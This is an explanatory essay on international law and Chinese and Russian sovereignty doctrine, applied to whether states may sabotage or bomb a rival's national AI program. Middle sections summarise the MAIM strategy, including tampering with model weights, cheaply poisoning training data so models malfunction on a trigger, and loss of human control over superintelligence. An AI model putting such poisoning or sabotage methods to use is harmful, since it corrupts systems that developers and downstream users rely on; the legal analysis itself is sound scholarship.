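# Chinese and Russian doctrines of sovereignty and the use of force, and how they would apply to an attack on a national AI program

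## The rules on force and intervention that both states invoke

China and Russia present themselves as defenders of state sovereignty and condemn Western military interventions as breaches of international law. Both have also invoked self-defense to justify their own wars, China against India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and Russia against Ukraine in 2022. Their doctrines developed around borders, alliances and regime change, but they could also apply to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a government that feared a rival's progress might consider bombing or sabotaging its national AI program. A national AI program here means the laboratories, data centers, chips, data and staff through which a country pursues advanced AI, whether the program is owned by the state or by private companies.

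Neither China nor Russia appears to have said publicly how it would judge an attack on a national AI program, so any answer must be inferred from what the two governments have written and done elsewhere. Both use the terms of the same fairly small body of international law, most of it built on the 1945 UN Charter, and their positions are hard to understand without it.

### The ban on force and what falls outside it

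The UN Charter is based on the sovereign equality of the organization's members. Article 2(4) prohibits them from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Use of force here means military action by one state against another, or comparably destructive action.

The Charter has two exceptions of general use, and one is force authorized by the Security Council. Under Chapter VII, the Council may determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, or military action if those measures would be inadequate. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, which include China and Russia. Either state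 could veto a resolution authorizing force against itself, because a party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes under Chapter VII.

The other exception is self-defense. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense means that other states may help the victim. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately.

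Troops that a government invites onto its territory are not using force against it, so they need no exception to the ban on force. But the government can withdraw its consent. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, found that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had accepted Ugandan troops in its eastern border area, that it needed no particular formalities to withdraw its consent, and that it had done so by 8 August 1998 at the latest. Uganda's operations continued until June 2003, and the Court held that they broke the ban on force (McGuinness 2006, *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*).

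### When force amounts to an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the "use of force", and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack". The Charter defines neither term, though the difference between them can determine whether a state may respond with force in self-defence.

The International Court of Justice distinguished the rule on force from the rule on intervention in its 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In early 1984, people in the pay of a US agency laid mines in Nicaraguan ports, and US agents helped to plan attacks on ports and oil installations. The United States defended these actions as collective self-defense, mainly on behalf of El Salvador, whose rebels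 Nicaragua had allegedly armed. It then refused to take part in the main phase of the case. The Court rejected the self-defense claim by twelve votes to three. The Chinese judge, Ni Zhengyu, voted with the majority, though judges do not represent their governments. A reservation in the US acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter as a treaty, so they ruled on customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding.

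The International Court of Justice distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms by their scale and effects. A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have been one rather than "a mere frontier incident". Giving rebels weapons or logistical help is not an armed attack. It may still be an unlawful use of force or intervention, but it does not give the victim state a right of self-defence under Article 51.

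A state can therefore suffer illegal force and still have no right of self-defense against it. The US government has long rejected this reading of the law and holds that any illegal use of force can trigger the right, which is one reason American legal arguments about limited strikes often start from a different premise than other states' arguments.

The Court also held that a state may use force to defend another only if that other state has declared itself the victim of an armed attack and asked for help. El Salvador first did both publicly in August 1984, years after the US operations began. The United States had never sent the Security Council the report that Article 51 requires, and the judges remarked that this was hardly consistent with its stated belief that it was acting in self-defense.

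A second American case shows the importance of proof. US warships destroyed three Iranian offshore oil complexes in October 1987 and April 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war. The National Iranian Oil Company owned the complexes and ran them commercially (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*). The second round of strikes followed the mining of a US frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*. The International Court of Justice (2003) found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine inconclusive, and held that the incident was not an armed attack by Iran on the United States. It also found too little evidence that the complexes had a significant military presence. A government that wanted to strike a company's data center because of its military role would likewise need evidence of that role.

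### Necessity, proportionality and imminence

A state's response to an armed attack in self-defense must be necessary and proportionate. Both conditions come from customary international law rather than the text of Article 51, and the two sides in the *Nicaragua* case agreed that they apply.

Force is necessary only if the danger cannot be stopped without it. The International Court of Justice held that the US measures against Nicaragua failed this test. They began months after the Salvadoran government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive, which it had done by January 1981. The court reasoned that the main danger to that government could by then be removed without any American operation in Nicaragua.

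Proportionality concerns the size of the response. Mining Nicaragua's harbors and attacking its oil installations was far out of proportion, however many arms had reached El Salvador's rebels. The strikes on the Iranian platforms also failed the tests of both necessity and proportionality. US forces had hit one platform as a target of opportunity, which undercuts the claim that they had to destroy it.

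Imminence matters only when a state claims self-defense before it has been attacked. The classic source is a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in British Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River in 1837 and destroyed it. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defense so immediate and overwhelming that it left no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Bombers already on their way to the border would meet that standard, but a factory that will produce bombers in three years would not.

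The two examples show the difference between preemptive force, used against an attack believed to be imminent, and preventive force, used against a capability that might later be used in an attack. Officials often call both "preemptive."

Lawyers disagree about whether preemptive force is lawful. Some argue that Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defense only "if an armed attack occurs". Others reply that the article calls the right "inherent", so the older customary law, including the *Caroline* rule, survived the Charter's adoption in 1945. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice expressly took no view because neither side had relied on an imminent attack.

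Preventive force has much weaker legal support. The United States had argued before the International Court of Justice that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The court answered that no rule limits a sovereign state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, and that this applies to every state. The passage concerns armaments in general, not any particular weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with a right to destroy a capability merely because it is dangerous.

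Uganda's defense of its war in the Congo came close to a preventive claim. According to Quimbee's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a study aid for law students, a Ugandan High Command document justified the operations as a way to "secure its legitimate security interests". The listed aims included preventing future genocidal attacks from Congolese soil and guarding against threats of invasion. The Court again declined to rule on self-defense against imminent attacks, but it described these aims as essentially preventative and held that Article 51 does not allow force to protect perceived security interests beyond its terms. Uganda's case had other weaknesses, so the judgment does not clearly show how the Court would treat a claim based on prevention alone.

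### Non-intervention

A state can unlawfully intervene in another's affairs without using force. The rule against such intervention is customary, and the standard account of it again comes from the *Nicaragua* judgment. Article 2(7) of the Charter restricts only the United Nations itself, which it bars from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement under Chapter VII.

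Under the International Court of Justice's test, an intervention is prohibited only if it meets two conditions. First, it must bear on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. Second, it must use coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. Coercion is most obvious when a state uses force, either directly or by supporting armed groups. American support for the contras qualified because the United States intended it to coerce the Nicaraguan government on matters that were Nicaragua's to decide. The Court did not need to establish whether the United States also wanted to overthrow that government.

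The Court treated economic pressure differently. The United States had stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and finally imposed a full trade embargo. The Court did not regard any of this as a breach of non-intervention, although the embargo did violate a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. Evidently a measure can do harm, and be meant to, without being coercive in the legal sense. The judges dealt with the point in one sentence and did not explain what would make economic pressure coercive, and governments have argued about it ever since.

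The Court found no general right to intervene in support of an opposition whose cause seems worthy. It reasoned that a government's request already permits intervention, so little would remain of the principle if an opposition's request did too. It also found no right to intervene against a state because that state has chosen a particular ideology or ally. The Court quoted its 1949 ruling in *Corfu Channel*, a case in which Britain had swept Albanian waters for mines and claimed a right to do so to secure evidence. The Court had objected that such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States".

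International law also gives sovereignty some protection apart from the bans on force and intervention. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found that unauthorized US flights over Nicaragua violated the country's sovereignty, without asking whether the flights were coercive.

### Countermeasures

A state that suffers a lesser wrong may take countermeasures, a limited form of self-help that international law allows because there are no international police to enforce it. A countermeasure is an act short of force that would normally be unlawful, taken to make another state stop its own unlawful act. If one country illegally bars another's airlines, for example, the second may suspend landing rights that it owes the first under a treaty.

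In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts codifications of international law, set out strict conditions for countermeasures. The other state must first have broken an obligation, so building something alarming does not justify countermeasures if it breaches no rule. The response must be proportionate, must aim at bringing that state back into compliance, and must end when the breach ends. Normally the injured state must also demand compliance beforehand, though it may act at once where its rights urgently need protection.

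Countermeasures may not involve force. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that even if Nicaragua had done everything the United States accused it of, only the states it had injured could have taken countermeasures, and those had to be proportionate. The United States, as a third party, had no right to take countermeasures, least of all forcible ones. The Court declined to decide how the direct victim of a small-scale use of force may respond. In a separate opinion in the later Oil Platforms case, Judge Bruno Simma argued that such a victim may take limited military measures to defend itself. His view has supporters, but the Court has never adopted it.

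### The Five Principles and the 1970 Declaration

Besides the Charter, Beijing and Moscow rely most on two other texts, including in their joint declarations. The older is the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, from the preamble to a 1954 agreement between China and India on trade with Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. China later wrote them into the preamble of its constitution. They contain no exceptions and no procedure, so they can't be used to determine when a state may fight. When China and India went to war in 1962, each called the other the aggressor.

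The other text, the Friendly Relations Declaration, has far more legal substance. It appears in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970) and elaborates seven principles, including the ban on force, non-intervention and sovereign equality. The declaration denies states any right to intervene in one another's affairs "for any reason whatever". It forbids reprisals that involve force, as well as economic, political or other measures to coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. The language on coercion is broader than anything the judges were willing to apply to the American embargo.

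General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states by themselves, but the International Court of Justice treated consent to the Declaration as evidence that states accept its rules as law. The Court noted that the United States had described a 1965 resolution on intervention as only a statement of political intention, but had made no such remark about the Declaration in 1970.

Two clauses make it harder to read the Declaration purely as a defense of sovereignty. In the first, the UN General Assembly specified that the paragraphs on force neither enlarge nor diminish the cases in which the Charter allows it, so every dispute about Article 51 remains unresolved. The second concerns self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their own political status. It protects the territorial integrity of states that respect this right and so have a government "representing the whole people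 belonging to the territory". Some lawyers infer that a state that shuts part of its people out of government may forfeit the protection, and that part may then secede. Lawyers still dispute whether the clause supports any such right.

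## The legal arguments for attacking a rival's AI program

The best-known case for attacking a rival's AI program comes from strategists rather than lawyers. *Superintelligence Strategy* was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, because it would expect to end up at the rival's mercy if the project succeeded.

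Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, as they describe it, states use "preventive sabotage" rather than waiting to retaliate, and acting first is much harder to justify in law than responding to an attack.

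The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with espionage to find out what the rival is building. Insiders could then tamper with chip factories, training data or a model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), while hackers secretly disrupted a training run so that the finished system performed poorly. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The last step would be physical attacks on data centers. According to the paper, some leaders would likely contemplate such attacks, but they are probably unnecessary.

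Much of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's "Superintelligence Strategy" is a prediction about what frightened governments will do, which needs no legal basis. But the paper also recommends that states keep the threat of sabotage alive and make clear which projects would provoke it. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter covers threats of force as well as its use, and the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be. A government that openly threatened to bomb data centers would therefore need a legal justification for the threat itself, even before any attack. The paper argues from states' incentives and doesn't supply one.

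Six months later, Hendrycks came closer to a legal argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that the critics had mistaken self-defense for aggression, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". That phrase doesn't settle whether sabotage would be lawful, because the right of self-defense in the UN Charter depends on an armed attack.

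No government appears to have publicly made a legal case for attacking a rival's AI program. Lawyers who write about AI and the use of force have often studied armed forces that use AI to help them decide when to fight. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026), for example, deals with AI's role in judging a response to an armed attack. An attacker's lawyers would have to build their own case. They could argue that the attack was self-defense, that it was too mild to break any rule, or that it protected humanity.

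### The self-defense argument

The self-defense argument treats a rival's AI program as the opening stage of an armed attack. At full strength it runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could disarm or destroy its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not rely on any promise that it would refrain.
3. Past a certain point in the program's development, no defense would work.
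4. A program close to that point is therefore an imminent armed attack.
5. Disabling it is necessary, and does no more harm than the danger warrants.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the first three steps. They expect superintelligent researchers to develop new weapons so quickly that their owner could escape nuclear deterrence. They say American promises of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia. They place the point of no return during or soon after an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then become unassailable.

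The facts behind the first step are disputed. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads. A rival could also steal the leading model and stay close behind. Even if the attacker's government is right about all of this, it must still show that a terrible danger amounts to an armed attack.

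The attacking state's best legal argument is that imminence depends on opportunity rather than time. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations by experts whom NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia convened, supports this reading. Most of the experts thought a state may act when it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the rival's attack is not close. An intelligence recursion looks like such a case.

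Even on that reading, the other state must be clearly committed to launching an armed attack, which makes the fourth step the weakest. A laboratory that trains a model is using no force against anyone, and its government may have no plan to use any. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of an "imminent threat" to a rival's existence, but the imminent event they describe is the possession of a capability. They substitute distrust for the evidence of a decision to attack that the law requires. A strike on that basis is preventive force, which is hard to reconcile with what the judges in the *Nicaragua* case said about armaments.

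Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, reached much the same result when they applied the law to China specifically. They wrote a 2024 book chapter on sabotaging the data that China uses to develop AI, and summarized it in *Attacking Big Data*, a post on Articles of War, a law-of-war site run from the US military academy at West Point. They concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, which rules out a response in self-defense. AI systems have become far more capable since they wrote, but their conclusion doesn't depend on the systems being weak, because a state can build something very dangerous without attacking anyone.

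#### Whether a rival could know in time

An attacker would also have to prove its case. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China can reliably see how far the other has advanced. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a model that needed much less infrastructure than competing American models. Analysts could also overestimate progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips only to prepare a national cloud-computing service, American analysts might infer a rush to superintelligence.

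Arnold worries that such errors would make MAIM unstable. They would also undermine a claim of self-defense. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the American claim of self-defense failed partly because the evidence that Iran had laid a mine was inconclusive, and the intentions behind a training run are much harder to identify than a mine.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that there is no obvious point at which to act. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI development can advance in small steps, none of which looks like the one that justifies an attack. They also observe that governments regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable.

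Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is itself a usable red line, and that rivals would have time to notice one because most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't depend on precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and although they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

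This is a fair reply as strategy, but it creates a legal difficulty, because the time that lets a rival detect a recursion also makes the danger less imminent. A government with a year in hand can protest, negotiate, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council, so it cannot claim it had no choice of means and no moment to deliberate. If the jump took days, the danger might well be imminent, but the government would probably learn of it too late or act on a guess. There may be a period between these extremes when a state knows enough and has run out of alternatives. The self-defense argument depends on that period existing and on the attacker recognizing it.

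Hendrycks and Khoja fall back on the claim that "norms will adapt". Nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage once governments understand what superintelligence could do. They may be right, since customary law changes when enough states act differently and claim a right to do so. But by arguing that states may come to accept sabotage, they come close to conceding that states don't accept it now, and China and Russia would be among the states whose acceptance mattered.

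#### Which data centers an attacker could hit

States have already attacked data centers in war. On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike soon damaged a third in Bahrain. These strikes are a weak precedent for the self-defense argument, because Iranian state television linked them to the centers' supposed support for enemy military operations, not to fear of superintelligence. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the strikes, also sets aside the question of whether Iran was entitled to use force against the two countries.

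Even if an attacker could establish a right of self-defense, the law of armed conflict would restrict what it could hit. A data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. An enemy military must be using it or planning to use it. Past training of a military system there is not enough. A commercial laboratory's training center might meet the test, but the attacker would need evidence about that particular building.

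### The below-force argument

Corn and Jensen's second conclusion is more useful to an attacker. Having denied that the United States could act against Chinese AI in self-defense, they argue that it might not need to. If sabotage stays below the level of force, then nobody has to prove an armed attack, and arguments about imminence, in their words, "quickly fall away". The below-force argument has four steps:

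1. Corrupting data or software, without physical damage, is not a use of force.
2. International law has no rule against sabotage as such, just as it has none against espionage.
3. Sabotage that merely slows a program does not coerce the other government, so it is not prohibited intervention.
4. No other rule forbids it.

Corn and Jensen are referring to data poisoning, which means corrupting the data an AI system learns from so that the system later malfunctions. Kurosaki (2026) reports in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that researchers have shown an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular input triggers the malfunction.

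The first step is reasonably secure for an operation of this kind. William Boothby, a former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal services, supports it in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). He argues that a state does not use force or commit an armed attack merely by taking non-forceful action to stop another state from using AI-enabled force against it, if the action does not harm third countries. But this covers only part of the MAIM proposal. A cyberattack that wrecked a power plant would look much more like force. Corn and Jensen acknowledge that many people regard Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear program, as a use of force, although they knew of no state that had said so.

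A covert operation can still be violent. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes paying criminals to cut a data center's cables or blow up the building. A state that hired a bomber would be in much the same legal position as the United States was after people in its pay mined Nicaragua's ports.

Corn and Jensen support the second step with two historical examples. German agents blew up a huge store of munitions in New York harbor in 1916, when the United States was still neutral. In the early 1980s, they write, the United States passed the Soviet Union doctored software that eventually caused a pipeline disaster. These examples show that states commit sabotage in peacetime, but they are poor evidence that states think it lawful, because states seldom claim a legal right to commit it. Kurosaki, writing about cyber operations and drawing on the *Nicaragua* judgment, argues that a state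 that breaks a rule while denying that it did so leaves the rule intact, and that only an open claim of right would weaken it.

#### Coercion and sovereignty

The third step depends a good deal on the saboteur's purpose. Corn and Jensen accept that data poisoning could be coercive if the United States meant it to dictate China's actions or deprive China of "some protected prerogative". Kurosaki thinks secret poisoning falls outside the rule on intervention, at least as Britain understands it, because the victim remains free to choose its own policy, even though it gets a worse result.

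MAIM fits the description of coercion rather well. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to "communicate rising discomfort", so that the rival gives up dangerous research and negotiates. Sabotage that the victim mistakes for bad engineering has the best chance of avoiding the rule on intervention, but it can't communicate that discomfort. Once the victim understands the message, the sabotage starts to look like pressure on a government to change its policy, which is close to what coercion means.

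The fourth step is the weakest under the ordinary reading, because most states that have taken a position hold that sovereignty itself restricts cyber operations. In Kurosaki's classification, France and the African Union treat any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on another's territory as unlawful, while most Western states require something more, such as physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty has yet emerged, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

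The United States or Britain could therefore sabotage a model without contradicting its own stated legal position, but would find it harder to persuade others that the sabotage was lawful. Even on the middle view, sabotage that makes a model fail arguably causes a loss of functionality. Kurosaki notes that the victim might be unable to show this for months or years, but that is a problem of proof. If the sabotage is unlawful, the victim gains a right to take countermeasures.

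The saboteur could itself try to justify the attack as a countermeasure, but only if the rival's program had already violated international law. Corn and Jensen think that in most cases China's AI research has not done so.

A saboteur may also struggle to keep the damage small. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, points out in Articles of War's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026) that civilian and military systems often share datasets. Poisoned data can spread to medical or humanitarian systems that were not targets, and engineers may never be able to remove all of it. Corn and Jensen's conclusion applies to "carefully crafted precision tools", which they do not advocate using, and White gives reason to question how precise such tools can be.

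### The protective argument

The protective argument starts from the possibility that humans would lose control of a superintelligence, which would harm the state that built it as well as others. A government that feared this might not care much who built the system. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even allies would have reason for grave concern if a state began an intelligence recursion.

The most forceful versions come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls, he wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke it. The reasoning can be put in five steps:

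1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods might escape human control and kill everyone.
2. The danger extends to every country, wherever the system is built, and nobody could undo the harm.
3. Sovereignty does not include a right to impose such a risk on the rest of the world.
4. Peaceful means of stopping the project have failed.
5. Other states may therefore stop it by force, using no more than they need.

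Experts disagree widely about the first step. In the MIRI proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. They consider even that unacceptable, and note that governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. This is a strong argument for precautions, but it does not by itself establish a right to bomb another country.

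The last step is the weakest, because the Charter contains no exception for force used to prevent a catastrophe, however large. States have argued for decades, most famously over Kosovo, about whether they may use force to rescue people from their own governments, even when the killing is already under way.

Article XII of the proposed treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeals to self-defense. It describes superintelligence as a threat "to the life of all people", invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, and says that the scale and speed of the danger may require preemptive action. If anything, this is harder to justify legally than the usual argument for preemptive self-defense, which at least involves a hostile government that might one day attack. A laboratory that loses control of its own system has had an accident, and Article 51 gives no right of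 self-defense against another country's accidents before they happen.

#### What a treaty could change

A treaty would still improve the attacker's legal position in some respects. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. This limit would provide the clear line that MAIM lacks. A member that crossed it would breach the treaty, so the others could respond with countermeasures short of force.

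But the treaty is meant to stop superintelligence "anywhere on earth", and it would not bind a country that refused to join. Its members can't give themselves a right to attack a non-member. If the treaty conflicted with the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter would prevail under Article 103.

A state could also plead necessity, which can excuse breaking an international obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested. The International Law Commission's 2001 rules exclude it for breaches of peremptory norms, which allow no exceptions, and the Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. Necessity might therefore excuse some cyber sabotage, but hardly an airstrike on another state. The rules also exclude the plea if the state helped create the danger, and a government racing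 to build its own superintelligence would have trouble showing that it had not.

The one remaining lawful route to force is authorization by the Security Council. Without any new doctrine, the Council could find that a superintelligence project threatened international peace and authorize members to destroy it. This could work against a project in a smaller country if Washington and Beijing agreed on the danger and the other three permanent members did not object. The Council could not authorize an attack on a program in the United States, China or Russia unless that country's government chose not to use its veto.

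## The joint Chinese and Russian position on sovereignty and force

China and Russia have set out a shared view of the rules on force and intervention in a series of joint documents, two of which deal only with international law. Foreign ministers Wang Yi and Sergei Lavrov signed the first in Beijing on June 25, 2016. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's text, *The Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2016), has ten short paragraphs. The two governments agreed on a longer version in Moscow on May 8, 2025, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text of it, *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), has twenty-four. Neither deals with an attack on a technology program, but they are the closest the two countries have come to an agreed doctrine on when one state may use force against another.

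### Equal sovereignty and the right to interpret the law

The doctrine starts from sovereign equality, which both governments call crucial to stable international relations. It holds that states have equal rights whatever their size, and that no country's model of development is superior to another's. Outsiders may not interfere in how a country governs itself. States may use force only in self-defense or with the authority of the Security Council, and they should settle disputes through procedures that the parties have accepted.

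Most of this restates the Charter and the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. The more distinctive claim is that all states may take part "on an equal footing" in making, interpreting and applying international law. Brunk (2016), in *China, Russia, and International Law*, takes this to mean that Western states may not create or change norms while leaving out non-Western or developing countries. She connects it with a deeply held conviction in both China and Russia that international law has long been a tool of Western imperialism, and that sovereignty is the main legal defense against it.

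If states have an equal right to interpret the law, Western governments cannot decide among themselves that a new kind of force is lawful, but Russia can also interpret Article 51 for itself, and no other government's interpretation outranks Russia's. Both declarations require states to comply with the law consistently and in good faith, but they provide for settling disagreements only through procedures that the parties have accepted. In the Security Council, a permanent member can veto any finding against its own claim of self-defense.

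In 2025 the two governments added to their joint position the ordinary rule that treaties do not bind other states without their consent. Either government could cite this rule if a coalition tried to enforce a ban on superintelligence against a non-member.

### The objection to the "rules-based order"

Western governments often describe the international system as a "rules-based order", a phrase that can cover treaties, institutions and looser standards of conduct. Beijing and Moscow suspect that it means rules written by a few states for everyone else. In February 2022 they opposed replacing accepted arrangements with "rules elaborated in private by certain nations or blocs of nations" (USC US-China Institute, *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022*, 2022). In the 2025 declaration they objected to harmful acts committed under the "false pretense" of a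 rules-based order. In a May 2026 declaration on a multipolar world, they warned against letting the rules of a "narrow circle of states" replace generally recognized law (translation published by Lottaz, *Russia & China issue Declaration on Multipolarity*, 2026).

Brunk thought the 2016 emphasis on equality was probably aimed at parts of human rights law, the right to democracy and the responsibility to protect. The responsibility to protect is the doctrine that other states should act, through the Security Council if force is needed, when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities.

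The objection has some merit. The phrase "rules-based order" does not appear in the Charter, and governments have never agreed on which rules belong to it. A state that bombed another to uphold that order, without a claim of self-defense or a Council resolution, would have a weak legal case under the ordinary reading of the law too.

But China and Russia object less to rule-making by small groups of states when they are members. In the 2025 declaration they endorse norm-making by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and by the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security body, where it serves the region and the participating states. They could defend this by saying that such rules bind only the participants. They want the Security Council at the center of world affairs, and their veto there is harder to reconcile with equal sovereignty.

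### What changed between 2016 and 2025

The 2025 declaration reiterates the 2016 one, but the two governments reworded several clauses and added others.

| Subject | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic principles | Commitment to the Charter, the 1970 Declaration and the Five Principles | The same texts, with a list of principles that includes self-determination and that states must respect "in their entirety and interdependence" |
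| Interpretation | Every state has an equal right to make, interpret and apply the law | The same right; general international law also governs whatever treaties leave out |
| Force | Condemns "unilateral military interventions" | Condemns those without a basis in self-defense or a Chapter VII resolution |
| Non-intervention | Condemns interference that aims to change "legitimate governments" | Condemns any interference, "in particular" with that aim |
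| Choice of system | No separate clause | Each country may choose its own development path and its political and economic system |
| Sanctions | Treats unilateral sanctions "not based on international law" as an example of double standards | Condemns unilateral sanctions that violate international law and lack Council authority |
| Immunity | One paragraph on states, their property and their officials | Three paragraphs, covering central bank assets and absolute immunity for serving heads of state |
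| "Rules-based order" | No clause | Opposes its use as a pretext |
| AI | No clause | Opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' affairs |

#### The exceptions for self-defense and Council authority

In 2016 China and Russia wrote that states must refrain from force that violates the UN Charter, and that the two governments "therefore condemn unilateral military interventions". Read alone, that phrase condemns every unilateral intervention. In 2025 they condemned only interventions "not based on individual or collective self-defense or Security Council resolutions".

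The fuller sentence on force in 2025 may only be a clarification. The word "therefore" ties the 2016 condemnation to force that breaks the Charter, so the Charter's two exceptions were arguably implied. The governments also expanded many other clauses in 2025, so the added length is not remarkable in itself.

The war in Ukraine may also explain the change. By 2025 Russia had invaded Ukraine and invoked Article 51, and critics could quote the unqualified 2016 sentence against it. The new sentence lets Russia condemn unilateral interventions without condemning its own. China can sign it without endorsing Russia's claim, because it does not settle whose claims of self-defense are valid. The timing fits this explanation, but Russia had already annexed Crimea when it signed the 2016 sentence, so it was evidently willing to accept wording that could be used against it. Neither government appears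 to have explained the change publicly, and without an explanation or a drafting record, the link to Ukraine is a guess.

Beijing and Moscow may also have wanted a more exact standard to hold the United States to. Washington can dismiss a general complaint about intervention more easily than a question about which of the two permitted grounds for using force applies. But it can answer that question too, as it did when it claimed self-defense over Nicaragua and the Iranian oil platforms.

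The new wording matters for an attack on an AI program because the attacker would almost certainly claim self-defense. China or Russia could have relied on the 2016 sentence alone. Under the 2025 sentence, they would have to show why the claim failed. They would have to argue from the Charter and customary law, as other states do, because the 2025 sentence omits Article 51's condition, "if an armed attack occurs", and does not address imminent attacks.

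Read literally, the 2025 sentence also covers some interventions requested by a government, since invited troops may have neither a Council resolution nor a claim of self-defense. Russia's air campaign in Syria, which began in 2015 at the Syrian government's request, would comply only if Russia also called it collective self-defense. The sentence was presumably meant to cover only force used without consent, but it does not include that limit.

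#### The wider rule on interference

China and Russia have widened their condemnation of interference, although they have narrowed their condemnation of force. In 2016 they condemned interference "with the aim of forging change of legitimate governments", which limited the condemnation to attempts at regime change. In 2025 they inserted "in particular when undertaken" before that phrase, so regime change is now the leading example and the condemnation also covers interference with more modest aims.

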